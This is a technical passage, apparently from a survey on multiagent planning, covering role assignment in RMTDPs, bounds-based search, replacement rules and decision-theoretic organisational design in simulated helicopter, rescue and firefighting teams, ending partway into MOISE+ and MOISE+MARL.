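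Roles can speed up planning in practice because they reduce the number of actions an agent has to consider at any moment. However, Nair and Tambe prove that roles do not make the worst case easier. It is NEXP-complete to decide whether an RMTDP has a role-taking policy and a role-execution policy that together earn at least some target reward within T steps. The proof treats an ordinary team decision problem as an RMTDP without role-taking actions, and it converts an RMTDP into an ordinary problem by putting role-taking and role-execution actions into one set.

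More surprisingly, their second theorem shows that the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the role-execution policy is already given, so that an agent's role completely determines what it does. To prove this, Nair and Tambe take an arbitrary team decision problem and, for each of its actions, create a role that contains only that action. Taking a role always succeeds and changes nothing else in the world.

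In Dec-Tiger, for example, the three actions become the roles of listener, left-door opener and right-door opener. The agents have nothing to decide within a role, but they can change roles between actions. An agent can take the listener's role twice, then choose a door opener's role based on its private observations. Choosing a role is then the same as choosing an action, so an algorithm that found the best role-taking policy for every RMTDP could solve every Dec-POMDP.

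The number of role-taking policies follows the formula for joint policies, with the number of roles in place of the number of actions. If six agents can each choose among four roles after every observation history, then with two possible observations and three steps they have about 1.9 × 10^25 joint role-taking policies.

### Leaving only the first assignment open

The second theorem depends on agents being free to change roles at any time in response to their private observations. Nair and Tambe remove most of this freedom. The team-oriented program determines what an agent does in each role, and its interpreter determines when an agent changes roles. The initial assignment therefore settles the whole joint policy, so the planner can calculate the policy's value once it has chosen that assignment.

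If the helicopters are identical, only the number in each role matters. Six helicopters can fill four roles in 84 ways, compared with 4^6 = 4,096 if the planner had to distinguish them. In general, n identical agents can fill m roles in

C(n + m − 1, m − 1)

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Ten identical helicopters have 286 possible assignments.

Some assignments can wait until the team has learned more. Nair and Tambe's second test problem, RoboCupRescue, simulates a city after a disaster. Fire engines must put out two fires before ambulances can rescue the civilians trapped there. The planner assigns the engines at the start, but the ambulances receive their roles only after the engines report how many civilians are at each fire. The planner therefore has to choose how to divide the ambulances for every possible report.

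This makes the list much longer. For five engines at three stations, four ambulances and five civilians, Nair and Tambe's formula gives 281,250 conditional assignments. With seven ambulances, it gives about 4.7 million.

### Replacing a failed agent

The value of an initial assignment depends on how the team replaces agents that fail. The interpreter in these experiments uses STEAM's replacement rule. Let F be the role of the failed agent and R the current role of an agent that could replace it. The second agent takes over if

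Criticality(F) − Criticality(R) > 0,

where a critical role has the value 1 and any other role has the value 0. An agent therefore changes roles only if the failed agent's role is critical and its own is not. In the helicopter mission, the only critical role is that of the last surviving scout. If one of three scouts crashes, the transports stay where they are. If all three crash, a transport becomes a scout.

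This rule is quick to apply but ignores the penalty for changing roles and the time left to finish the mission. In *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams*, Nair, Tambe and Marsella compared it with a rule adapted from FC Portugal, a RoboCup soccer team. Under the adapted rule, a transport replaces a failed scout if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for the change plus the loss from having one fewer transport. This calculation assumes no further failures.

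Both rules started with three scouts on route 2 and three transports. The benchmark was a policy that chose the best response to each failure based on when it happened and whether it was the first, second or third. Nair and colleagues varied the cost of changing roles while holding the probability of failure at 0.1, then varied the probability while holding the cost at 12. STEAM came close to the benchmark when either the probability or the cost was low. When both were higher, the rival rule did better.

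Nair and colleagues also tested versions of STEAM that each chose the best response to only one failure. Doing this for the second failure brought no gain, so STEAM was already handling it well. Doing it for the third failure did better than either of the original rules. STEAM always replaces the last scout, even when the replacement cannot reach the destination before the deadline.

Improving the response to one kind of failure takes much less computation than searching all role-taking policies. For one kind of failure, the planner chooses whether to replace the agent at each of T possible times, which gives 2^T policies, or 1,024 for ten time steps. Choosing a separate response to each of three kinds of failure raises the number to 2^30, or about a billion.

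### Evaluating an assignment by beliefs

Even a short list of assignments takes a long time to evaluate if the planner has to follow every observation history. At each step, it calculates the immediate reward and then considers every possible next state and joint observation. Over T steps, the total work grows in proportion to |S|² × |Ω|^(T+1), where |S| is the number of states and |Ω| is the number of joint observations.

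An agent running a team-oriented program does not use its whole history, however. It chooses its actions from a list of private beliefs, such as "the last scout has crashed". These beliefs are statements that the agent accepts as true, unlike the probabilities that make up a belief in a single-agent decision problem. Nair and Tambe therefore calculate the value of a policy from the agents' current beliefs:

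Vᵗ(s, ψ) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ Z(o | a, s′) Vᵗ⁺¹(s′, ψ′).

Here ψ contains all the agents' beliefs, and a is the joint action the program prescribes for those beliefs. The sums run over all next states s′ and joint observations o, and ψ′ contains the beliefs after each agent updates them with its observation.

The planner saves computation because different histories can lead to the same beliefs. Suppose a transport is watching two scouts. It may see both crash at once, or one after the other in either order. In each case it ends up believing that scouting has suffered a critical failure and makes the same decision, so the planner has to evaluate that situation only once.

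If Ψᵢ is the largest number of belief states that agent i can have at any one step, the work is now proportional to

|S|² × |Ω| × Ψ₁ × … × Ψₙ × T,

multiplied by the cost of updating the beliefs. The horizon T is no longer an exponent. Two agents with ten possible belief states each have only 100 combinations for the planner to consider at each step. If the team could receive four joint observations per step, it would have about a million histories after ten steps.

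This method does not reduce the value of the plan, because the program does not use the details that the planner leaves out. It saves nothing if the agents' beliefs amount to a complete record of their observations, but in Nair and Tambe's two test problems, the number of belief states grew only linearly with the number of steps.

### Pruning the list of assignments

The planner can also avoid evaluating most of the assignments. It first groups them by their place in the organisation tree. In the helicopter mission, every assignment with the same number of scouts belongs to one group, however the scouts divide among the routes. The planner then calculates an upper bound for each group, meaning a value that no assignment in the group can exceed. Nair and colleagues give these bounds for six helicopters:

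| Scouts | Transports | Assignments in the group | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4,167 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3,420 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 2,773 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 1,926 |
| 5 | 1 | 21 | 1,179 |
| 6 | 0 | 28 | 432 |

The search, a form of *branch-and-bound*, starts with the group that has the highest bound, the three assignments with one scout. The best of these is worth 1,500.12. The search can then discard the groups with no scouts, five scouts and six scouts, because their bounds are lower than this value. Nair and Tambe say that this step discards 65 of the 84 assignments, but the three groups they name contain only 50.

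Next, the planner evaluates the six assignments with two scouts. The best one sends both scouts along route 1 and is worth 2,926.08. This value exceeds the bounds for three and four scouts, so the planner discards those groups too. It has found the best of the 84 assignments after evaluating nine of them and calculating seven bounds.

The bounds come from the plan tree. Nair and Tambe's main method, MAXEXP (for "maximum expected reward"), treats scouting, transport and the remaining scouts' flight as separate parts. For each part, it finds the highest value that any assignment in the group could achieve from any possible starting situation, then adds these values. For two scouts and four transports, the diagram in Nair and colleagues' paper gives 84 for scouting, 3,300 for transport and 36 for the remaining scouts, for a total of 3,420. The text of both papers gives 3,330 for transport, which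 does not produce that total.

The sum is never lower than the value of any single assignment. A real assignment has to serve for all three parts, and the way scouting ends determines how the other two parts, which run in parallel, begin. MAXEXP can choose a different assignment for each part and start each part in its most favourable situation. The search therefore never discards the best assignment.

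Calculating a bound is usually faster than evaluating the whole group because different assignments often produce the same situation at the start of the next part. In the worst case, no two assignments do and the bounds are too high to rule out any group, so the search does about twice the work of evaluating every assignment directly.

A second method, NOFAIL, calculates the bounds as if no agent ever failed, which leaves far fewer possible futures to consider. The table above uses NOFAIL bounds. The planner still allows for failures when it evaluates an individual assignment.

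NOFAIL is valid only if failures never increase the expected reward of a policy. Nair and Tambe expect this to hold in most problems, but there are exceptions. If an agent is poor at its role and a much better agent can replace it only if it fails, the team might earn more when failures are possible. The NOFAIL bound could then be lower than the true value of an assignment, and the planner might discard the best assignment.

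### How much faster the search becomes

Nair and Tambe measured the effect of each technique separately. The helicopter tests used teams of three to ten. The rescue tests had five fire engines, five civilians and a varying number of ambulances.

| Method | Compared with | Team | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating every assignment by beliefs | Evaluating every assignment by histories | 7 helicopters | 12-fold |
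| MAXEXP with beliefs | Evaluating every assignment by beliefs | 8 helicopters | 16-fold |
| NOFAIL with beliefs | MAXEXP with beliefs | 10 helicopters | 47-fold |
| MAXEXP with beliefs | Evaluating every assignment by beliefs | 4 ambulances, 5 fire engines | 29-fold |

These factors come from teams of different sizes, so multiplying them does not give the speedup for any one team. With more than seven helicopters, the planner could not evaluate every assignment by observation histories within a day. A team of ten would have had roughly 100,000 histories for each assignment.

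Pruning helped more in the rescue problem because the list of assignments was much longer. With seven ambulances, MAXEXP evaluated 89 times fewer assignments and groups than a full search would have. With ten helicopters, it evaluated about 10 times fewer.

NOFAIL had a larger advantage in the earlier experiments by Nair and colleagues, where it was 180 times faster than MAXEXP with ten helicopters. NOFAIL does well in this mission because crashes are a major source of uncertainty. In the rescue problem the agents cannot fail, so the two methods are identical.

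### How good the assignments are

The best assignment depends on the risks the team faces. In one comparison by Nair and Tambe with six helicopters, the best assignment had four transports and two scouts. When they raised the probability of a crash on every route, it had three of each, and when crashes were impossible, it had five transports and one scout.

Nair and Tambe tested whether this reasoning about risk was worthwhile by comparing their method with two simpler ones. One used constraint optimisation to choose an assignment from fixed rewards, ignoring crashes. The other allowed for crashes but assumed that every helicopter could see everything. A scout's probability of crashing at each step was 0.1 on route 1, the longest and safest, and 0.2 on route 3, the shortest and most dangerous. Waiting transports noticed 96 to 98 percent of crashes.

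With six helicopters, constraint optimisation sent one scout along route 3. The method that assumed full visibility sent two along route 1. The full RMTDP method added a scout on route 2, because the transports might not notice if the scouts on route 1 crashed. Across team sizes, the full method brought the most transports to their destination on average and constraint optimisation the fewest. With four helicopters, modelling what agents can see brought no gain, because the full method and the one that assumed full visibility chose the same assignment.

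These helicopter results come from calculations within the model, since the original simulator was no longer available. For RoboCupRescue, Nair and Tambe could try the assignments in the simulator itself. They used five fire engines, five ambulances and five civilians, and compared their method with three kinds of alternative:

- the assignments of three researchers at their university, who knew RoboCupRescue and had no time limit;
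- RescueISI, their own entry in the 2001 competition, which had finished third and relied on local decisions;
- a model that allowed for uncertain outcomes but assumed full visibility.

They judged the assignments first by the number of civilians who died and then by the damage that fire did to the buildings.

In the first setting, the five civilians were equally likely to be split 4–1, 3–2, 2–3 or 1–4. Over 40 runs, an average of 1.95 civilians died under the RMTDP assignment, compared with 2.55 under one researcher's assignment. Another researcher's assignment came close to the RMTDP result, and building damage hardly differed.

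In the second setting, there was an 80 percent chance that four civilians were at the first fire and one at the second, and a 20 percent chance of the reverse. Average deaths over 20 runs were as follows:

| Method | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| RMTDP | 1.54 |
| Model assuming full visibility | 1.98 |
| RescueISI | 3.52 |

Much of the difference comes from the more likely case, in which four civilians were at the first fire. All three researchers and the full-visibility model sent four ambulances there and one to the second fire, which was not enough to save the civilian at the second. The RMTDP method sent three to the first fire and two to the second. RescueISI sent every ambulance to the second fire, and everyone at the first fire died. One researcher also sent four of the five engines to the first fire, and the single engine at the second could not stop the fire from spreading.

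The differences in deaths between the RMTDP method's plans and the researchers' plans were statistically significant in both settings. But the test involved only three people and one scenario, so it is weak evidence about human planners in general.

Nair and colleagues had earlier checked whether the model ranked assignments correctly, in a scenario with seven fire brigades, five ambulances and seven trapped civilians. The model's top-ranked assignment saved six civilians, its fifth-ranked assignment saved four, and one that it predicted would do badly saved two.

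### Errors in the model

The probabilities that people supply for the model may be wrong. Nair and Tambe therefore chose assignments with a deliberately faulty model and evaluated them in the correct one. With six helicopters, the result did not change when the crash rate for route 1 was between 15 percent too low and 10 percent too high. Beyond this range, the planner chose too few or too many scouts. With a 25 percent error, an average of 2.554 transports arrived, compared with 1.997 under constraint optimisation.

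The rescue problem was more sensitive to errors in the model. When the model overstated the probability of fire spreading by 20 percent or more, the engines concentrated on one fire. When it overstated by 15 percent or more how quickly the civilians' health would decline, the planner did not try to save some of them. In both cases as many civilians died as under RescueISI, so planning for uncertainty no longer had a benefit. Understating the decline in health by only 5 percent changed how the planner divided the ambulances.

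### The best assignment for a given plan

Branch-and-bound with valid bounds finds the best initial assignment for a given team plan and replacement rule. The upper bounds apply only to assignments within that plan, so they cannot be used to determine whether a different plan would have a higher value. Nair and Tambe do not bound how far the result may fall below the value of the best joint policy.

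The replacement experiments show that this loss can occur, since a better response to the third failure would have improved the team's results. Nair and colleagues suggest alternating between improving the assignment and improving the replacement rule, holding one fixed while changing the other. This procedure can stop before it finds the best combination, as can solvers that improve one agent's policy at a time.

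A planner could bound the value lost through its choice of assignment by solving the easier problem in which every agent sees the whole state. The team cannot do better with less information, so the loss is at most the difference between that problem's optimal value and the value of the chosen assignment. Nair and Tambe use a model with full visibility to choose a competing assignment, but not to calculate such a bound.

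## Limiting what each role may see, do and value

A role assignment determines who scouts and who carries, but each agent may still have a large planning problem. Its role can make this problem smaller by limiting which facts the agent considers and which actions it may take. A role can also change what the agent counts as a reward, which changes which plan looks best but not how many plans are possible. Researchers have measured how these changes affect planning time and reward, mostly in simulations of firefighting.

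### Long-term guidance for local decisions

The approach goes back to Corkill and Lesser's *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination* (1983), which divides coordination into two concurrent activities. The team maintains an organisational structure that sets each member's general responsibilities, and each member works out what those responsibilities currently require. A companion paper, *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984), describes the structure as a set of "ballpark" decisions that affect many agents and do not quickly go out of date.

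Their agents were computers in a network, each tracking vehicles from its own unreliable sensor data. Without such guidance, one computer in an earlier three-computer network for understanding speech found a good interpretation of its part of a sentence, then kept producing worse ones because it could not turn to anything else. Another, with noisy data, quickly reached a wrong interpretation and distracted the computers that had better data.

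Corkill and Lesser required only that an organisation ensure that at least one computer covered each part of the problem and that the computers could combine their results with the processing power and communication they had. They did not look for the best possible organisation, arguing that even in a small network, the effort of working out every computer's exact activities would far outweigh the benefit. In the vehicle-tracking simulator, a setting controlled how much weight a computer gave to its organisational role compared with requests from other computers and its own goals.

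### An organisation as a change to each agent's model

Sleight and Durfee (2012) formalised this idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Characterization of Organizational Influences*. Each agent i has a local model ⟨Sᵢ, αᵢ, Aᵢ, Pᵢ, Rᵢ, Tᵢ⟩ of the states it distinguishes, the probabilities of the starting states, its actions, its transition probabilities, its rewards and its horizon. Each agent finds the best policy for its own model independently, and these policies together form the joint policy. An organisation replaces one or more parts of each agent's model.

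If an agent can see everything its local state includes, it needs an action for each local state and time step instead of one for each observation history, which makes its problem an ordinary single-agent one. The local state may still leave out important facts, such as where the agent's teammates are.

In their example, agents move around a grid and put out fires. An agent can move one cell in any of four directions, fight the fire in its cell or do nothing. Fighting a fire lowers its intensity by 1 per step, however many agents are fighting it. At each step, the team loses points equal to the total intensity of the fires, and at the deadline it loses ten times the intensity of any fire still burning. An agent sees its own position and all the fires but not the other agents, so it plans as if it were alone. Two agents will often both go to the most intense fire first, where the second has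 no additional effect.

An organisation can change each part of the local model:

| Part | Example of a change | Effect on the agent's search |
|---|---|---|
| State features | Leave out distant fires | Fewer states to plan for |
| Actions | Forbid moves out of an assigned area | Fewer choices, and fewer states within reach |
| Rewards | Penalise leaving the area | The same policies, ranked differently |
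| Transitions | Expect others to put out some fires | The same policies, ranked differently, and often more states within reach |
| Starting state | Station the agents apart | A different set of states within reach |
| Horizon | Plan fewer steps ahead | Fewer decisions to plan |

Removing state features can shrink the policy space far more than removing actions. On a grid of 50 cells with two fires of intensity 0 to 3, an agent has up to 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 local states. If a rule picks one of six actions in each state, there are about 3 × 10^622 possible rules. Forbidding one action everywhere leaves about 10^559. Leaving one fire out of the state instead cuts the number of states to 200 and the number of rules to about 4 × 10^155. As in the formula for joint policies, removing actions reduces the base, while removing state features reduces the exponent.

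Changes to rewards and transitions often have to be made together. Suppose one agent can clear a road that only its teammate will use. A bonus in the first agent's model gives it a reason to clear the road, but the teammate will not set out if its own model assigns a low probability to the road being clear. The organisation can raise that probability without specifying who will clear the road or how.

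An organisation can also add state features, such as which fire each teammate is fighting. The agents would have to send messages to keep these features up to date, so Sleight and Durfee tested only the removal of features. They also did not test changes to the starting state or the horizon in isolation.

### Two agents and two fires

The first experiment was small enough for Sleight and Durfee to compute the best joint policy as well. Two agents started from fixed positions on a grid ten cells wide and five high. Two fires, each with an intensity of 1, 2 or 3, appeared at random positions. The deadline left enough time for either agent to put out both fires alone.

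The baseline was the local model described above, in which each agent plans as if alone. Three organisations changed it:

- *Strict partition* gave one agent the western half of the grid and the other the eastern half, and removed all moves out of an agent's half.
- *Small overlap* gave each agent seven columns, so that both could work in the middle four. It also changed the transition probabilities to allow for fires that the other agent would put out.
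- *Full overlap* let both agents go anywhere and changed only the transition probabilities.

The changed probabilities came from a simple assumption that the other agent would go to its closest fire, then to the fire closest to that one, and so on. These were the average results over 1,500 episodes:

| Method | Reward | Initial planning time (ms) | Replans per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −15.97 | 86 | 1.32 |
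| Strict partition | −16.15 | 12 | 0.26 |
| Small overlap | −14.74 | 27 | 0.16 |
| Full overlap | −14.70 | 70 | 0.14 |
| Best joint policy | −14.37 | 24,558 | 0.00 |

Small overlap closed about three-quarters of the gap between the baseline and the best joint policy and took less than a third of the baseline's planning time. An organisation can improve on the baseline because agents that plan separately do not find the best joint policy.

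Strict partition was the fastest method but earned less than no organisation. Two fires at random positions fall in the same half of the grid about half the time. One agent then has to put out both while the other can do nothing useful. If the agents' areas overlap slightly, the other agent can often reach one of the fires.

Sleight and Durfee computed the figure for the best joint policy for agents that can see each other's positions, so it is an upper bound on what agents without this information can earn. Small overlap therefore lost at most 0.37 points per episode and strict partition at most 1.78. These losses include the value loss of the restriction and whatever the agents lost by planning separately.

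The last column of the table shows how often an agent met a situation that its plan did not cover. This happened most in the baseline, because an agent that plans as if alone does not expect fires to shrink while it is elsewhere. The simulation paused while an agent replanned, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of an organisation.

### Charging for planning time

Because fires keep burning while agents plan, Sleight and Durfee converted the initial planning time into simulation steps and kept the agents idle for those steps at the start. When computing was slow compared with the fires, strict partition did best. As computing became faster, the more flexible organisations overtook it, and when computing took almost no time, the best joint policy outperformed them all.

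The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of where the ranking changes. The intensities of the two fires add up to 4 on average, so each idle step loses about 4 points. Small overlap takes 15 ms longer to plan than strict partition and earns 1.41 points more, so the extra planning is worthwhile if the agents have more than about 43 ms of computing time per simulation step. Full overlap overtakes small overlap at about 4 seconds per step, although the difference in reward between them is tiny. The joint policy needs about five minutes per step to score highest. These estimates ignore the extra penalty for missing the deadline, which would make slow planning even worse.

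### Ten agents, one change at a time

A second experiment compared the parts of the model separately, with ten agents and ten fires on a 25×10 grid. Each agent had a primary area of 5×5 cells and a secondary area that extended three cells beyond it. Sleight and Durfee put this same division of work into the agents' models in different ways:

- The *action* version removed moves out of the two areas.
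- The *state* version left out everything beyond them.
- The *reward* version added a penalty equal to the square of the agent's distance from its primary area.
- The *transition* version allowed for fires that others would put out. It also left out distant fires to keep planning manageable, so it did not test transitions entirely by themselves.
- The *combined* version used all of these.

Each version ran for 100 episodes with the agents starting evenly spread over the grid and 100 with all of them starting in the centre.

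| Version | Reward, spread | Planning (ms), spread | Reward, centre | Planning (ms), centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −107.40 | 1,646 | −436.7 | 10,912 |
| Reward | −91.45 | 1,817 | −242.0 | 11,051 |
| Transition | −85.14 | 14,606 | −222.5 | 10,859 |
| Action | −94.14 | 551 | −264.5 | 621 |
| State | −94.14 | 1,237 | −254.4 | 1,588 |
| Combined | −87.51 | 5,476 | −250.4 | 2,652 |

Removing actions reduced planning time by two-thirds when the agents started spread out and by 94 percent when they started together, and also raised the reward. Changing the reward function raised the reward somewhat more than removing actions did, but saved no planning time. The transition version earned the most reward from both starting positions. When the agents started spread out, however, it took almost nine times as long to plan as the baseline, because each agent had to prepare for many ways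 the fires might shrink. But an agent then replanned less than once per episode, compared with almost eight times in the baseline.

The combined version earned less than the transition version in both cases. Sleight and Durfee attribute this to the penalty, which makes agents hurry to their own areas instead of fighting fires on the way. With a central start, the combined version also did worse than the reward version, so the benefits of the separate changes do not simply add up. The problems were too large to compute the best joint policy, so the experiment gives no bound on the value loss.

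### What counts as unorganised

The measured benefit of an organisation depends on what the agents would have done without it, so a researcher could make any organisation look good by starting with badly designed local models. Even local models that nobody designed as a team impose some organisation, because they determine what each agent can see, do and value.

Sleight and Durfee try to make the comparison fair by giving each agent as much of the team's problem as it can see and act on, but no information about its teammates. In the firefighting task, every agent then tries to put out every fire.

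This baseline still depends on where the agents start. If they are spread out, each prefers the fires near it, and they divide the work fairly well. If all ten start in the same cell with the same model, they move as a group and fight one fire at a time. No agent has to replan, because the fires shrink exactly as they would if it were alone. With the same organisation, the transition version reduced the team's losses by 21 percent in the first case and by 49 percent in the second. Placing the agents at random would not be neutral either, since the fires are also placed at random.

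### What an organisation should leave alone

If an organisation replaces a whole part of an agent's model, it can overwrite things the agent knows better. Sleight and Durfee (2013), in *Organizational Design Principles and Techniques for Decision-Theoretic Agents*, therefore split each part into smaller factors, which the organisation can add, alter or block individually. They propose that the organisation influence only the factors through which agents affect each other. In the firefighting task, putting out a fire changes the situation for everyone, but one agent's movement does not affect another's.

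To test this principle, they gave each cell a delay, which is the probability that a move into the cell fails. The agents knew the exact delays. The organisation's model of the delays was either exact or blurred by averaging neighbouring cells 10 or 100 times. Over 3,000 episodes with two agents, the team's reward changed as follows compared with agents that had no organisation:

| What the organisation influenced | Exact delays | Blurred 10 times | Blurred 100 times |
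|---|---|---|---|
| Only interactions between agents | +1.45% | +1.40% | +1.40% |
| Interactions and movement | +1.45% | −6.24% | −7.30% |
| Only movement | +0.01% | −7.41% | −8.29% |

Influencing movement barely helped when the organisation's information was perfect and did considerable harm when it was imperfect. Influencing only interactions cut the number of states the agents considered when planning by about a third, whether or not the delays were exact.

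The average gain of 1.45 percent is small because the agents started far apart and usually chose different fires anyway. In the 5 percent of episodes where the organisation mattered most, the gain was 23 percent. These were mainly episodes with an intense fire between the two agents, where both would have gone to that fire without the organisation. The room for improvement was also limited. In a small sample that Sleight and Durfee could solve completely, the best joint policy earned only about 3 percent more than agents with no organisation and involved about a hundred times as many states.

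### Designing organisations automatically

People wrote the organisations in these tests. *Automated organization design for multi-agent systems* (Sims, Corkill and Lesser, 2007) had earlier presented KB-ORG, a program that assigns long-term roles to agents using descriptions of the roles and agents, the organisation's goals and the expected conditions in its environment. Sleight and Durfee's programs instead start from the agents' decision models and work out which parts to change.

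The first of these, in the 2013 paper, solves a sample of problems for the whole team and looks for patterns in the solutions. To save computation, it plans in terms of whole tasks, such as putting out a particular fire, and afterwards estimates which individual moves the plan involves. It then changes the agents' models in three ways:

- If an agent never takes a certain action in a certain state in any of the solutions, the program blocks that action there.
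- If a state feature never affects what the agent does, the program removes it.
- For the features that remain, the program adds the probable effects of the other agents to the transition model.

The program solved either 50 or 150 of about 22,000 possible starting situations. Its organisations raised the average reward by 2.06 and 2.17 percent, slightly more than the 1.45 percent of the best hand-made one. But in the 5 percent of episodes where the hand-made organisation gained 23 percent, the program's organisations gained only 4 and 14 percent. The larger sample also left the agents with more planning to do, because the resulting organisation reduced the number of states by 19 percent instead of 39 percent. The program blocks only what no agent needed in the situations it solved, and a larger sample contains more exceptions.

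### Trading reward for computation

A stricter organisation might save a great deal of planning at a small cost in reward. Sleight and Durfee (2014), in *Multiagent Metareasoning Through Organizational Design*, built a second program that weighs one against the other. It looks for the organisation with the highest value of

R − C/b,

where R is the team's expected reward, C is the average cost of an agent's planning and b sets how cheap computation is. A small b makes planning expensive and favours strict organisations.

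The program cannot compare all organisations. An organisation can rule out any of the joint policies and rank the rest in any order, so the number of organisations grows with the factorial of the number of joint policies. One-step Dec-Tiger has only nine joint policies but 986,409 possible organisations.

It therefore adds one restriction at a time, choosing whichever improves the total most. For a restriction that blocks action a in state s, the expected loss of reward is

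x(s, a) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)],

averaged over the sample problems. Here x(s, a) is the probability that the agent reaches s and takes a under the best joint policy. Q(s, a) is the reward the team can expect after that choice, and a′ is the next-best action. If an agent would use an action in 2 percent of episodes, and the next-best action would earn 3 points less, blocking it costs 0.06 points on average. The program gains by blocking it if the computation saved, divided by b, is more than 0.06.

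The planning time saved depends on how many states and links between states the restriction removes from the agent's problem. Sleight and Durfee measured how much time each state and link adds. In a problem with 1,000 states, for example, removing one more state saved about 8 microseconds.

The program computes the best joint policy for each sample problem once and uses it to score every restriction. This is much faster than solving the problem again for each restriction, but the scores are reliable only while the organisation still permits that policy. For instance, blocking one of two routes to a fire may do little harm, but blocking both prevents the agent from reaching it.

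Sleight and Durfee limited the program to rules that depend on an agent's position, such as "do not move east from this cell". They also gave it only the average delay, so that it could not micromanage the agents. The program designed organisations from 300 sample problems, each with two agents and two fires. When computation was penalised very heavily, it left the agents with a single action, fighting the fire in their own cell. When computation was penalised very lightly, it kept every action that an agent was ever expected to need.

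In between, the program often made movement one-way, so an agent could enter a cell but not go straight back. The agent then spent no time considering plans that undid its own moves. It also had less reason to rush across the grid to an intense fire, since it could not return to the closer ones.

On 1,500 new episodes, agents in looser organisations earned more reward and took longer to plan, as intended. For each penalty on computation, the best organisation was approximately the one the program had designed for that penalty. None of the organisations raised the reward above that of agents without one, but they greatly reduced computation. In the earlier ten-agent experiment, removing actions had raised the reward, because the organisation kept agents from crowding around the same fires. Two agents that start far apart seldom do this.

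### How broad a rule should be

One-way movement works when each agent has one fire to fight, but it can prevent an agent from reaching a second. Sleight and Durfee (2015), in *Effective Influence Abstractions for Organizational Design*, therefore raised the number of fires to four and compared rules of different breadth. The broadest rules allowed an agent the same actions in every state. The narrowest rules specified the allowed actions separately for each combination of position and time step, so each rule covered one six-hundredth of the agent's model.

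Very broad and very narrow rules both did badly over 300 test problems. A very broad rule covers situations that call for different actions, so the program must allow them all and saves little planning. A very narrow rule covers too few sample problems to show whether it will work in new ones. The best of the first six types of rule combined position with blocks of several time steps, and each rule covered 1/200 of the model.

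Sleight and Durfee explain the results with three measures. *Inclusivity* is the share of an agent's model that a rule covers. *Uniformity* is how consistently the situations it covers call for the same restriction. *Variance* is how much the estimated benefits and drawbacks differ between those situations. Good rules had moderate inclusivity, high uniformity and low variance. When variance was high, the program's estimates were unreliable, and it sometimes produced a worse organisation when computation was penalised less, even though the stricter one it had designed before was still available.

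Searching for the ideal grouping of situations would take too long, so they suggest grouping situations in which the agent is working on the same task. In the firefighting problem, they used the number of fires still burning to indicate the current task and combined this number with the agent's position. These rules did about as well as the best earlier ones and were less sensitive to how many sample problems the program had seen. The result supports using roles tied to subtasks, although the evidence comes from one small simulated world.

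Programs given only one-third or two-thirds of the test problems often produced higher-scoring organisations than programs given all of them. With more samples, a broad rule had to cover more unusual cases, so the programs allowed extra actions that were not worth the added planning.

Finding the best joint policies for the sample problems takes nearly all of the program's running time, and searching for restrictions takes well under 0.1 percent. Automatic design of this kind therefore requires sample problems small enough to solve for the whole team. It is worthwhile only if the team uses the resulting organisation many times.

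### Switching to another organisation

An organisation may stop suiting its team over time. Corkill and Lesser had proposed that a network should look for signs of this, work out alternatives and weigh the benefits of reorganising against the drawbacks. Sleight and Durfee made this procedure precise by attaching the designer's expectations to each organisation. In the ten-agent problem, the designer expected an average of one fire in each agent's primary area. If some agents regularly had several fires and others none, the organisation probably did not suit the team.

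After each episode, the agents pool their observations e and calculate the probability of each possible environment M. They then choose the organisation Θ with the highest value of

Σ P(M | e) × E[R | Θ, M] − c(Θ₀, Θ).

E[R | Θ, M] is the expected reward of organisation Θ in environment M. The designer estimates it beforehand by simulation. The last term is the cost of switching from the current organisation Θ₀, which is zero if the team keeps Θ₀.

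Suppose an organisation specialised for fires in the east would earn −80 if most fires were there and −120 if most were in the west, while a general one would earn −95 in either case. If the agents are 70 percent sure that most fires are in the east, they can expect −92 from the specialised organisation, so they should switch to it if switching loses them less than 3 points. At 95 percent certainty, they should switch if it loses them less than 13.

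In the experiment, a random draw every 20 episodes decided whether fires were more likely in the east or the west. The agents could use an organisation specialised for either side or a general one. Agents that kept one specialised organisation throughout did badly, those that kept the general one did better, and those that could switch generally did best. When the penalty for switching was small, the switching agents had to give enough weight to older episodes, or a few unusual fires could make them adopt the wrong organisation.

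This method still works only if the designer has foreseen the possible environments and all the agents share their evidence and switch together. Sleight (2014), in *Agent Aware Organizational Design*, adds that every transition and reward in the model implies an expectation, so a designer has far too many to pass on. The designer would have to select those that help agents decide when to adapt.

### Roles, missions and obligations in MOISE+

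Changes to a decision model are hard to read as a description of a team. Organisational modelling languages describe the same kinds of limits in terms of roles and duties. One of these is MOISE+, which Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) present in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*. It has three parts:

- The *structural specification* lists the roles and groups. It defines which agents may communicate with or give orders to which others, which roles one agent may hold together and how many agents each role needs.
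- The *functional specification* is a plan hierarchy, here a tree of goals that agents pursue in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. It groups these goals into *missions*, each of which is a set of goals that an agent commits to together.
- The *deontic specification* links the other two by stating which missions each role permits or obliges its holder to take on, and when.

In the paper's football example, a team scores by moving the ball to midfield, then to the attack, then into the goal. The goalkeeper may start this play. Once it starts, the midfielders have to commit to the missions of receiving the ball and passing it to an attacker. A midfielder tries to get the ball only after it has reached midfield, because moving it there comes first in the goal tree.

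The structure excludes some of the things agents could do, but many of the remaining options may not serve the team's purpose. The goal tree adds plans that have worked before, so the agents do not have to find a new plan each time. If no stored plan fits the situation, the roles still apply. Hübner and colleagues designed the two parts to be largely independent, so a team can change its plans without redefining its roles. They do not specify how an agent decides whether to obey.

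### Hard limits and incentives in learning

Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025), in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use MOISE+ for agents that learn their policies by trial and error. Their system, MOISE+MARL, turns roles and missions into three kinds of rule:

- An action rule lists what an agent in a given role may do after a given history and observation.
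- A penalty lowers the reward when the agent does something else.
- A bonus raises the reward when the agent's history shows that it has reached one of its mission's goals.

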